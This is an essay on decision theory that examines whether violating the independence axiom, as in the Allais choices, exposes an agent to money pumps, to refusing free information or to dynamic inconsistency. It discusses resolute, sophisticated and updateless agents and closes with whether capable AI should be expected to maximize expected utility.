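Petersen's results for trees with chance events cover only agents that satisfy independence. An agent that violates independence may reverse its ranking of two options after a chance event, even if its preferences are complete and it foresaw everything that could happen. It then either abandons its plan or pays to avoid a later choice where it might not follow the plan.

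### The Allais choices

Allais's two choices are easiest to describe as draws from 100 tickets. The first is between L₁ and L₂, and the second is between L₃ and L₄.

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L₂ | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₃ | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| L₄ | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

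Many people choose L₁ and L₄. They won't risk ending up with nothing when they could have a million for certain. In the second choice they will probably get nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

Let A be $1 million for certain, and let G be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. L₁ and L₃ each give an 11% chance of A, and L₂ and L₄ each give an 11% chance of G. The other 89% pays $1 million in L₁ and L₂ and nothing in L₃ and L₄. By independence, an agent that prefers A to G must choose L₁ and L₃, and an agent that prefers G to A must choose L₂ and L₄. The popular answers, L₁ and L₄, therefore violate independence. No utility function fits them either, because choosing L₁ requires 0.11u($1M) to be greater than 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0), and choosing L₄ requires it to be smaller.

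Lotito points out in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that this reasoning also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, which means that an agent cares only about the final probabilities, not about how many stages produce them. Someone who distinguishes an 11% chance of G from a 10% chance of five million could give the popular answers without violating independence.

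### Risk-weighted utility

Several theories allow the popular answers while keeping preferences complete and transitive. In rank-dependent utility theory, which *On The Independence Axiom* traces to Quiggin's work in 1982, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted according to how likely the agent is to do at least that well. If the outcomes from worst to best are o₁, …, oₙ, the value of a lottery is

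V = u(o₁) + Σ w(probability of oᵢ or better) · (u(oᵢ) − u(oᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n and the function w rises from 0 to 1. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version called risk-weighted expected utility as rational, on the grounds that a person may reasonably care about the overall shape of a gamble and not only about its average.

Suppose w(p) = p², and the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 2.

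| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 1 | 1 |
| L₂ | 0.99² · 1 + 0.10² · 1 | 0.9901 |
| L₃ | 0.11² · 1 | 0.0121 |
| L₄ | 0.10² · 2 | 0.02 |

This agent chooses L₁ and L₄, as many people do. In both choices, the riskier option lowers the chance of getting at least a million by one percentage point. Going from 100% to 99% lowers the option's value to the agent by 0.0199, but going from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021. The chance of five million adds 0.01 in both choices, which is less than the first loss but more than the second.

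### A plan the agent will not carry out

The first choice can also be presented as a tree. With probability 89%, the agent receives a million. Otherwise it reaches a choice node, where it can take a million for certain or the gamble G. Planning to take the million amounts to L₁, and planning to take the gamble amounts to L₂. At the start, the agent prefers the first plan, valuing it at 1 and the second at 0.9901.

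But if the agent reaches the choice node, only A and G remain. The gamble is now worth (10/11)² · 2, or about 1.65, compared with 1 for the million. A naive agent therefore takes the gamble, even though it had planned to take the million and its plan already accounted for everything it has since learned.

The agent's change of mind becomes a loss when we add a bonus for committing early. Rabinowicz (1995) shows this with a similar tree in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*. Suppose the agent can commit to the gamble before the draw and collect a bonus worth 0.005 whatever happens. That option scores 0.9951, so the naive agent refuses it and plans to take the million. When it later switches to the gamble, it has exactly what the commitment would have given it, minus the bonus.

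A sophisticated agent foresees the switch. It would accept the bonus, but it would also pay a fee to have the later choice removed. If it pays, it receives a million dollars minus the fee whatever happens, which we can suppose is worth 0.995. (If utility rises linearly up to a million dollars, the fee is $5,000.) If it refuses, it will take the gamble at the choice node, so refusing is worth only 0.9901, and the agent pays. This plan is dominated, because refusing to pay and then taking the million would have given it a utility of 1 in every state.

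The problem arises with other numbers too. Lotito reports an argument by the economist Mark Machina that anyone with Allais's preferences is inconsistent in one of two trees. An agent that prefers the gamble in a direct choice is inconsistent in the tree above. An agent that prefers the certain million is inconsistent in the other tree, where the 89% branch pays nothing, because it plans to gamble and then takes the million.

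A defender of the sophisticated agent can reply that the free plan was never available, since the agent would not have carried it out. Rabinowicz considers this reply and suggests that a dominating plan matters only if the agent can follow it. But the agent that pays the fee is sure to regret paying once it learns which branch it is on. On the 89% branch it has paid for nothing, and on the other branch it would rather have the gamble. Rabinowicz finds a similar case embarrassing but perhaps tolerable, because the regret need not last. Here, the agent will be glad it paid if it turns out that the gamble would have lost.

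Gustafsson rejects this defence when discussing cyclic preferences. He agrees that paying is reasonable given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent cannot rely on itself to follow the better plan. This seems right about the loss, because an expected utility maximizer in the same tree would never need to pay. *On The Independence Axiom* is therefore too generous in calling sophisticated agents immune to money pumps, since the plan they adopt can waste money even though they never depart from it.

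### Hammond's theorem

The tree shows that some violations of independence lead to inconsistency. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derives independence from conditions on behaviour across all decision trees, mainly separability and dynamic consistency.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, restates the result with explicit assumptions. If an agent has complete, transitive and continuous preferences and satisfies both separability and the reduction of compound lotteries, then it is dynamically consistent in every tree if and only if it satisfies independence.

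To see why consistency requires independence, suppose the agent prefers X to Y:

1. Build a tree that yields Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise leads to a choice between X and Y.
2. By separability, the agent takes X at that choice, as it would if X and Y had been the only options from the start.
3. By dynamic consistency, planning to take Y cannot have been acceptable at the outset, because Y is not acceptable now. The agent must therefore have preferred the plan to take X.
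4. By reduction, the two plans are simply the lotteries pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z. The agent prefers the first, as independence requires.

The third step requires a strong form of dynamic consistency, in which the plans the agent finds acceptable at the outset are the same ones whose continuations it finds acceptable later. A sophisticated agent always carries out the plan it adopts, but it fails this condition when it has to reject its favourite plan because it would later abandon it.

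Hammond's own version derives a preference ordering from what the agent would choose in each tree, rather than assuming one. An agent with preferential gaps would also fail his conditions, since no single ordering fits its choices between the egg and the album. The theorem is therefore an argument for completeness as well as independence, but only for someone who already accepts separability.

By the theorem, an agent that violates independence but accepts both separability and reduction will be dynamically inconsistent in some decision tree. Etchart-Vincent notes that an agent can avoid this by rejecting separability, as a resolute agent does, or by rejecting reduction. Rejecting reduction fits the behaviour of many people, who treat one-stage and two-stage lotteries differently, but it makes probabilities in a large tree awkward to work with.

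An agent can be inconsistent without losing anything, so the theorem alone does not show that violators follow dominated plans. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice* (2010) criticizes Hammond's argument and replaces it with one closer to a Dutch book, in which the agent's choices at different times add up to a sure loss. The bonus and the fee in the tree above likewise turn inconsistency into a loss.

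### Refusing free information

An agent that violates independence can also have a reason to refuse free information. Suppose the agent must choose between L₁ and L₂, and someone offers to tell it first whether the draw will come from the 89 tickets. If it declines, it chooses L₁, which is worth 1. If it accepts and learns that the draw will come from the other 11, it will take the gamble. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing L₂, which is worth 0.9901, so the agent declines. It would pay up to 0.0099 not to be told.

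According to Wakker's *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (1988), every violation of independence leads to a case like this if the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. An agent with such preferences that never refuses free information must therefore satisfy independence. Expected utility maximizers never have a reason to refuse free information, because they can ignore what they learn and choose as they would have anyway.

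Wakker assumes that the information changes only the agent's probabilities, which sets aside other reasons people have for not wanting to know something, such as fear of bad news or the effort of thinking about it. A referee objected that the argument tacitly assumes dynamic consistency. Wakker answered that the agent only has to foresee its later choice and be unable to prevent it, not approve of it in advance. The argument does assume separability, since an agent that stuck to L₁ after hearing the news would lose nothing by listening. Wakker concedes that the argument may look circular, and that some readers may prefer to take it as a proposal about how to set up decision theory.

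The harm comes from partial information. In *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Schlee shows that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. If our agent learned which ticket would come up, it would choose L₂ for the ten tickets that pay five million and L₁ for the rest. It would then always get at least a million, and it values the prospect of being told at 1.01.

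Refusing information can even seem sensible. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss the economist Peter Diamond's example of someone who must give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. Many would rather toss a coin than pick one, because tossing gives both a chance. That preference violates the counterpart of independence, since it makes no difference who ends up with the good. A person who wants to be fair in this way should settle which side of the coin favours whom before seeing how it lands, because assigning the sides afterwards is just another way of picking. Wakker's result still holds here, but the example makes it harder to treat every refusal of information as a fault.

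### Gustafsson's money pumps for independence

The tree with the fee is an instance of what Gustafsson calls the Independence Money Pump. In its general form, an agent prefers X to Y but prefers pY + (1 − p)Z to pX + (1 − p)Z. The agent starts with the mixture containing Y and can pay a small fee to keep it and end the sequence. If it refuses, a chance event gives it Z or Y, and if it gets Y, it can swap Y for X. It would swap, so refusing the fee means accepting the mixture containing X. If the fee is small enough, the agent prefers to pay it.

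Every step follows from a strict preference, so the pump is forcing, even for an agent that also has preferential gaps.

Allais's choices need a different pump if the agent has no preference between A and G, because then there is no direct preference to reverse. Gustafsson's solution uses a coin toss before the lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails | Overall chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | L₃ | L₂ | 5% of $5 million, 50% of $1 million, 45% of nothing |
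| Accept both swaps | L₄ | L₁ | 5% of $5 million, 50% of $1 million, 45% of nothing |

After the toss, someone will offer to swap L₃ for L₄ or L₂ for L₁ for a small charge, and the agent would accept either swap. Judged before the toss, however, the swaps leave its overall chances unchanged and cost it the charge, so it will pay half the charge beforehand to cancel them if it can. It could have had the same chances for free by refusing every offer.

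Apart from separability and foresight, the main assumption is that the agent prefers the smaller charge when two gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Even a very risk-averse agent can accept that. The pump therefore works against strict Allais preferences whether or not the agent's other preferences are complete.

These pumps rule out only reversals. An agent that prefers X to Y can also violate independence by being indifferent between the mixtures or by having a preferential gap between them. Gustafsson deals with indifference by replacing X with a slightly worse version that the agent still prefers to Y. By dominance and transitivity, the agent then prefers the mixture containing Y to the mixture containing the worse version of X, which is a reversal. As in the argument for transitivity, this does not work for a gap, which he rules out by appealing to completeness.

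For example, take an agent that is undecided between weighting chances by p², as before, and weighting them by p, as an expected utility maximizer does. It prefers one option to another only if both weightings favour it. In the tree with the fee, its options score as follows:

| Plan | Value with weight p² | Value with weight p |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Refuse the fee, then take the gamble | 0.9901 | 1.09 |
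| Refuse the fee, then take the million | 1 | 1 |

At the choice node, the gamble is worth 1.65 on one weighting and 1.82 on the other, so the agent prefers it to the million. But the agent has a preferential gap between L₁ and L₂, which violates independence. It also has a preferential gap between paying the fee and refusing to pay while knowing that it will gamble.

The pump no longer forces a loss, because the agent may refuse to pay. If it follows Petersen's rule and rejects any plan that is worse than another plan in the tree, it must refuse, since paying is worse than the free million on both weightings. It then takes the gamble if it gets the chance. The agent is still inconsistent under Hammond's theorem, because taking the million was acceptable at the outset but is not acceptable later. However, this inconsistency does not lead to a dominated plan, because L₂ is better than L₁ on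 one weighting.

The agent does need foresight, however. In the version with the bonus, it might refuse to commit, intending to take the million, but then gamble without the bonus. Without foresight, remembering the refused offer would prevent this loss only if the agent rejected a gamble it strictly prefers. Remembering past offers is therefore a weaker safeguard here than in the single-souring pump, where the agent has no preference between the remaining options.

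### Is it worse to give up independence than completeness?

In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argues for weakening expected utility theory by dropping completeness, which he treats as part of the ordering axiom. According to the *Editors' Note* to the debate that followed, Edward McClennen preferred to give up independence, and Hammond opposed any weakening of the theory.

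Seidenfeld's argument concerns a principle called dynamic substitution. Under this principle, replacing an option at one of a plan's later choice nodes with another that the agent finds exactly as good should not change whether the plan is acceptable.

Our agent with weight p² violates this principle if it is sophisticated, because replacing the gamble at the choice node with an equally valued sum of money changes what the agent does at the start. At that node, the gamble is worth about 1.65 to the agent, so some certain sum K, between one and five million dollars, is worth the same. If the node offers the gamble, going on scores 0.9901, and the agent pays the fee to get 0.995. If the node offers K instead, going on gives an 89% chance of utility 1 and an 11% chance of utility 1.65. That scores 1 + 0.11² · 0.65, or about 1.008, so the agent refuses to pay the fee.

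Isaac Levi's theory, Seidenfeld's preferred alternative, drops completeness and avoids this problem. Like Hare's prospectism, it permits any option that is best according to at least one of the agent's probability or utility functions. Two options are equally good in this theory only if every function ranks them equally. Replacing one with the other in a plan therefore leaves the plan's expected utility unchanged on every function, so the same plans remain acceptable. Replacing the egg with the album could change which plans are acceptable, but the agent has a preferential gap between those two, and the principle covers only exact ties.

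McClennen objected that dynamic substitution is too similar to independence to support it. Both require that the value of a part not depend on the rest of the gamble, and people with Allais's preferences reject this requirement. According to Rabinowicz's *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Seidenfeld tried to answer this objection with a separate proof of dynamic substitution. The proof uses backward induction and assumes that the agent always chooses among feasible plans according to one fixed ordering.

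Rabinowicz replies that the proof depends on what an agent may assume about a later choice between equally good options. Suppose the choice node offers both the gamble and K. The agent is indifferent between them once it gets there, but at the outset it much prefers the plan that ends with K. Whether it should pay the fee depends on how it expects to break the tie. It could work through the problem once for each possibility, or treat the two as equally likely, but the proof is invalid either way. Or it could count both plans as feasible because it might carry out either one. Rabinowicz argues that in this case an agent that violates independence has no reason to choose among feasible plans by a fixed ordering. This is plausible, since a plan's high rank is a poor reason to start it if the agent may well end up doing something else.

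*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice* agrees that the dispute depends on how to model these later ties, but finds Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than his critics did. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows a different kind of fault from the one in a money pump. An agent that pays the fee in one tree and refuses it in another, after an exchange of equally good options, does not thereby lose anything it could have kept.

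Comparing the money pumps is more direct, and it also shows that violating independence is worse for an agent than violating completeness. If an agent looks ahead and respects separability, a reversal of preference between mixtures is enough to force a loss. A preferential gap only permits the loss, unless the agent also follows Gustafsson's rule of precaution.

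## Can sticking to a plan protect an agent that violates independence?

An agent that violates independence pays the fee in the two-stage Allais tree because it expects to abandon its best plan. A resolute agent expects to keep to its plan, so it refuses the fee. If the draw brings it to the choice between the million and the gamble, it takes the million, even though it would gamble if the decision had started there. It therefore carries out L₁, the plan it liked best at the start, without paying the fee.

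In exchange, the agent gives up separability, so its decision depends on prizes it can no longer win. If the other 89 tickets paid nothing instead of a million, the same agent would plan to gamble, and would then gamble at a choice node with the same two options.

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that this exchange is fair because an agent that always follows its plan can't be exploited. Its author later qualified a similar claim about sophisticated agents after an objection from Thornley, who also complained that the essay ignores the arguments against resolute choice. Most of those arguments are about the agent's reason for taking the million.

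### Commitment or concern for past risks

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina both defend agents that take the million, but for different reasons. In McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in a 1990 book, the agent takes the million because it planned to, and would gamble without a plan. Its present self reaches a cooperative arrangement with its future selves, and the later self takes the million as its part of the arrangement.

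Machina's agent doesn't need a plan, because it still takes account of the risks it has already borne. At the choice node, it combines each option with the 89% chance of a million that didn't come up, then compares the resulting lotteries. The lottery with the million scores 1 and the one with the gamble scores 0.9901, so the agent prefers the million and isn't tempted by the gamble.

We could tell the two agents apart by not warning them that they would have a choice. Without a plan, McClennen's agent would gamble at the choice node and Machina's would take the million.

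Machina supports his view with a version of Diamond's fairness example, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide whether Abigail or Benjamin gets a treat. Before the toss, she is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but after the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give it to Abigail. This preference seems rational, even though it depends on a branch of the decision tree that is no longer possible.

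Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. Once we describe the outcomes this way, the mother's preference concerns only what can still happen. Similarly, people who choose L₁ over L₂ may dread the disappointment of missing an almost certain million. If so, ending up with nothing is worse in L₂ than in L₄, and their choices need not violate independence. An agent that cares only about money cannot use this defence.

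### Gustafsson's dilemma

If a resolute agent still prefers the gamble when it reaches the choice node, it acts against its own preference by taking the million, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such choices, arguing that an agent that follows its plan does better than it would have without one. In the Allais tree, for example, it gets the whole million instead of a million minus the fee. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to follow it at the choice node, where the alternative to the million is the gamble, which the agent prefers.

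The agent might instead have come to prefer the million because it adopted the plan, a view that Rabinowicz attributes to McClennen in *Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent would then be acting on its preferences, but Gustafsson thinks this vindicates the money-pump argument, because if an agent must change its preferences to escape exploitation, something was wrong with the old ones. He adds that changing one's preferences at the start is an option missing from the original tree. If we add that option, we can also attach a penalty large enough that the agent would rather not take it. He objects in the same way to the idea that adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it.

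Rabinowicz thinks resolute choice leaves the decision tree unchanged, because a resolute agent decides again at each node whether to continue with its plan. The agent doesn't decide once and then act automatically, so following a plan is still a series of moves in the original tree.

A defender of resolute choice can also argue that the agent still has the preferences in dispute. It still prefers L₁ to L₂, as it did before the draw, and it still prefers the gamble to the million in a choice made from scratch. Together, these two preferences violate independence. The agent only denies that a choice it reaches halfway through a plan is the same as a choice made from scratch.

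In *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, Jaffray (1999) draws a related distinction between preference and choice. He defines an agent's preference at a node as what it would choose if that were its only decision. In a larger tree, its choice may also reflect a compromise with its other selves. An agent that chooses against its preference in this narrow sense therefore isn't necessarily confused about what it wants.

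Gustafsson would reject this narrow sense of preference, because he takes a preference to reflect everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares about keeping to its plans, the description of each outcome should include whether it kept to them. The agent then chooses between a million as planned and a gamble that breaks the plan. Such an agent escapes the dilemma, because it acts on preferences it had all along. Gustafsson objects that these preferences are irrational, since having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He admits that this objection goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, which would place no limits on what an agent may care about.

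The dilemma therefore defeats Machina's version only if we add a claim about what is worth caring about. That claim is plausible for an agent that cares only about its final wealth, because prizes on a branch that didn't occur cannot add to it. The claim is less obvious for someone who thinks, as Buchak does, that the overall shape of a gamble matters.

Rabinowicz takes a position between the two sides. He sees resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have in varying degrees and which usually weakens over longer periods. He thinks it is good to have but that rationality doesn't require it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it decides. He compares an agent without self-control to a married couple with shared savings. Of three goods, x, y and z, the wife likes y best and z least, while the husband prefers z to y. Someone can trade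 with each in turn until the couple has paid to get back what it started with, though neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made a foolish trade.

Rabinowicz recommends "wise choice," in which an agent considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. In the Allais tree, a wise agent with strong self-control refuses the fee and takes the million, while one with weak self-control pays. On this view, the loss shows that the agent lacks self-control but doesn't by itself show that its preferences are irrational.

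### Planning without backward induction

Resolute choice also makes planning harder. An expected utility maximizer can solve a tree one node at a time, starting from the end, because the rest of its best plan is always the best option from that point on. This is Bellman's principle, the basis of dynamic programming. The principle fails in the Allais tree, where the best plan at the outset includes taking the million, even though the gamble is the better option at the choice node.

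Without the principle, the agent may have to compare whole plans. Suppose a chance event leads to one of ten choice nodes, each with two options. An expected utility maximizer can make ten separate comparisons, but this agent may have to compare 2¹⁰, or 1,024, plans. With thirty nodes, there are more than a billion plans.

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looks for a less demanding method. His main example is agents that dislike unknown odds. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one third, than on black.

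Suppose an agent with this preference will see a coin toss before it bets. It could plan to bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails, which wins with probability exactly one third whatever the mix. This plan comes with a guaranteed bonus of two cents, while a bet on red has no bonus. The agent can also buy the plan in advance as a package, but then the bonus is only one cent. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red after the toss, so it buys the package. It ends up one cent poorer than if it had followed the plan, whatever happens.

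Jaffray's remedy starts with a list of undominated plans. These are easy to find, because any plan that maximizes expected payoff for some positive probabilities is undominated, and backward induction can find such a plan. The probabilities are used only to generate plans, so the agent doesn't have to believe them.

In the simplest procedure, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice, the agent removes every move that is not part of an undominated plan and then reasons backward using its own preferences. In the Allais tree, this rules out paying the fee. The agent then continues without paying and gambles if it gets the chance. This plan is undominated, though it is not the agent's favourite. The procedure blocks money pumps and payments to avoid information. But it can still produce a dominated plan, because the agent may follow one undominated plan on one branch and a different one on another,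 and the combination may be dominated.

Jaffray's stronger procedures therefore keep the plans whole. Each later self can veto any plan that it scores more than a fixed amount below the best plan still available to it, and the first self picks its favourite from the rest. At the choice node in the Allais tree, the million scores about 0.65 less than the gamble. If the later self accepts a loss of that size, the agent carries out L₁. If not, the later self vetoes the million and the agent gambles. The agent avoids the fee in both cases.

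These procedures take less work than comparing every plan, but the list may leave out the agent's favorite plan, and the vetoes may eliminate every plan on it. The procedures also assume that the selves will cooperate, whereas standard game theory treats them as separate players and predicts sophisticated choice. Jaffray thinks cooperation is easier for them than for ordinary players, because parts of the same mind can't hide their intentions from one another.

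### Avoiding the conflict between plans and later preferences

Resolve is unnecessary if the agent's later preferences agree with its plan. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that they agree more often than critics suppose, because the critics assume the wrong decision tree. Hill's example is an investor in a drug company. She knows that the drug has a one-third chance of performing regularly, but not how the other two thirds divide between good and bad performance. She makes two choices between bets with the same prize:

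| Choice | First bet wins if performance is | Second bet wins if performance is | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular | Good | The first |
| 2 | Regular or bad | Good or bad | The second |

In each case she prefers the bet with known odds. The usual objection is that she will be inconsistent once the company reports whether performance was bad. If it wasn't bad, both choices are between betting on regular performance and betting on good performance. Separability requires her to choose the same way in both, so one of her later choices must contradict her earlier preference.

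Hill replies that this assumes she expects exactly that report. She might think the company could also say nothing. In the second choice, she could then prefer the first bet after hearing that performance wasn't bad, and the second bet after hearing nothing. Her initial preference for the second bet matches one of the preferences she expects to have, so she is not inconsistent.

Hill also proves a result that limits this defence. If the investor knows that she will learn exactly whether performance was bad, consistency requires her range of probabilities to be what is called rectangular, which rules out her pair of preferences. Hill concludes that anyone consistent with those preferences must think she faces a different tree. But Gustafsson assumes that the agent in a money pump knows its tree, and in the Allais tree it also knows all the probabilities. Hill's argument therefore doesn't protect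 an agent with Allais's preferences in that tree.

Hill treats refusals of free information in a similar way. If the investor expects to learn whether performance was regular, she never has a reason to refuse an additional report on whether it was bad. She may refuse the report if it would replace the news she expected, but then it isn't free, because she has to give up that news to get it. An odd consequence of this defence is that her beliefs about the drug can change as soon as she decides to accept a report, before she has read it.

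Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study a similar conflict in statistics, where researchers often choose a rule for using data before they see it. One popular criterion, minimax regret, selects the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. A rule's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible, given the true state of the world.

In a trial that assigns patients to an old or a new treatment by coin flips, the rule works like a vote. Each recovery with the new treatment and each failure of the old one is a vote for the new treatment, and every other result is a vote for the old. Suppose that by chance 1,000 patients get the old treatment and 550 recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. The new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and the old one gets 551, so the rule selects the old treatment, even though 99% of patients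 recovered with the new one and only 55% with the old.

Almost anyone who saw these data would abandon the rule. Lim and Park show that to defend its answer, someone would have to believe that the two recovery rates differ by only about 2.3 percentage points, when the difference in the data is 44. The problem also occurs with real data. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, researchers corrected some men's beliefs about how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the correction signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. The minimax regret rule recommends against giving men in this subgroup the correction.

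A resolute researcher would follow the rule anyway. Lim and Park propose criteria that don't require such resolve. The researcher assigns probabilities to the possible data sets, evaluates each action by its worst case given the data, and then uses the probabilities to average these worst-case values over the data sets. If two rules differ for only one data set, the comparison between them then can't depend on what they prescribe for the others. This restores backward induction, and the researcher never has a reason to abandon the rule after seeing the data.

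The agent in the Allais tree could do something similar by using its risk weights only at the choice node and ordinary probabilities before it. The gamble is worth about 1.65 at that node, so planning to gamble scores 0.89 + 0.11 · 1.65, or about 1.07, compared with 1 for the million. The agent would plan to gamble and then do so. But it would still choose L₁ over L₂ if a single draw settled everything, so it would have to give up the reduction of compound lotteries. It would also satisfy independence with respect to everything it learns before its last choice. Agents that use these approaches don't need resolve because they no longer violate independence in the way that would require it.

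### Updateless agents and utility functions

Some AI researchers have developed decision theories whose agents resemble resolute ones. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its initial point of view and follows it whatever it observes. It continues to care about worlds that its observations rule out.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on these theories, concludes that expected utility is a mistake. In a 2022 comment, Garrabrant argues that every argument for utility functions assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". *On The Independence Axiom* quotes the comment at length, endorses its argument, and treats this assumption as formally the same as independence.

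Garrabrant is right about Hammond's argument and the money pumps, since both rely on separability. But separability is a different assumption from independence, and an updateless agent can violate the first while satisfying the second. For example, in Newcomb's problem with the glass box, being disposed to leave the thousand dollars makes the million more likely. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of leaving the thousand is worth about $990,000 on average, and a policy of taking both is worth about $11,000. An updateless agent that maximizes expected money therefore leaves the thousand even when it can see the million. This violates separability, but the agent satisfies all four axioms because it ranks policies by expected utility.

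In the Allais tree, by contrast, what the agent does on one branch has no effect on the other. The expected utility of a policy is then a sum with one term for each branch, so the agent maximizes the total by maximizing each term. An updateless expected utility maximizer therefore makes the same choices as one that updates. An updateless agent can violate independence without paying the fee, but being updateless gives it no reason to do so.

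One can therefore reply to Garrabrant that an updateless agent still has a utility function, which it applies to policies. This holds if its preferences among the lotteries that policies produce satisfy the axioms, but someone still has to show that they should. Benja Fallenstein tried to in 2012 by imagining a genie that picks from every possible lookup table, each of which lists an action for every situation. Fallenstein reads independence as meaning that if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should find it more attractive before seeing the result.

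*On The Independence Axiom* accepts this argument for a genie outside time but not for agents inside it. Even this seems to concede too much, because a genie with the risk weights from the previous section could also rank lookup tables, and would put L₁ above L₂. Fallenstein's principle favours L₂, because the two plans are equally good after learning that the ticket is one of the 89, and the gamble is better after learning that it is one of the other 11. But an updateless agent has no obvious reason to give weight to how the plans would compare after an observation. The genie example therefore leaves open whether a policy's value must be a sum over its branches.

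### Does ergodicity economics violate independence?

The essay's main example of a successful violator comes from ergodicity economics, a programme developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a repeated bet doubles the agent's wealth on heads and cuts it by 60% on tails. Average wealth rises by 20% per round, but one head and one tail together leave the agent with 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of what it had. In the long run it would lose about 11% per round, so an agent that maximizes growth refuses the bet.

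When gains and losses multiply like this, maximizing growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. That is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so the agent satisfies independence. It cannot make both popular choices in Allais's problem, because no utility function fits both. At every later choice the agent's preferences agree with its plan, so it doesn't need to be resolute, although the essay describes it as naturally so.

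The essay argues for violating independence on the grounds that the utility function depends on circumstances. For example, maximizing growth leads to a linear utility function if gains add up instead of multiplying. Many readers replied that the description of the outcomes can include such circumstances. The author answered in a later note that independence would then be impossible to violate, because any pattern of choices would fit some description.

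This complaint isn't fair, because Gustafsson restricts what can go into an outcome. He treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Whether money can be reinvested at compound rates can be part of an outcome, since it affects what the money is worth to its owner. Ten dollars that will compound and ten dollars that won't are therefore different outcomes, and an agent can value them differently without violating independence. To show a violation, one would have to keep the circumstances fixed and find that mixing two options with the same third option reverses the agent's preference.

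The essay gives an example of this form where the third option is either ten million euros or five. It argues that the larger sum acts as a safety net, so the agent can take more risk with the rest of the lottery. But in a mixture the agent receives the third option instead of the other two, so if it has to live with the result of the risky choice, it doesn't have the ten million. If it gets the ten million in either case, its final wealth is different, and a logarithmic utility function already explains why it takes more risk. The example also reverses the pattern in Allais's choices, where people play safe when the common prize is a million and take the risk when it is nothing.

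The essay's treatment of Ellsberg's urn fails for a different reason. It argues that a growth maximizer should dislike unknown odds because the growth rate is a concave function of the probability p of winning, which would make average growth across possible urns lower than growth at the average probability. For an agent that bets a fraction f of its wealth at even odds, the essay gives the growth rate as

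g(p) = p · log(1 + f) + (1 − p) · log(1 − f).

With f fixed, the growth rate is linear in p, so the two growth rates are equal and the agent has no reason to avoid the unknown urn. The essay is right that knowing the odds would let the agent choose a better f, but an expected utility maximizer values that information too.

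## Should capable AI be expected to maximize expected utility?

The forecast that capable AI will maximize expected utility cannot turn out false if outcomes may include anything at all. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the whole history up to that point. For example, a robot that lies on the ground twitching maximizes the function constructed this way from its behaviour.

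A reader supplied the one correction the recipe needs. If the robot earned a point for each correct twitch, it could earn more by stopping to recharge its battery and then twitching for longer. The function must therefore give no points for any step after the robot first departs from the pattern.

The same reply works against money pumps. Suppose an agent pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple. Bales points out that the agent may value a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a similar example, in which an airline claims to have money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home.

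### Redescribing the Allais choices

Violations of independence disappear in the same way. In a version of Allais's problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed in, so these preferences violate independence if only the money matters.

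Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, let an outcome include what the other option would have paid. If the agent receives y and would have received z from the other option, its utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)), where λ is positive.

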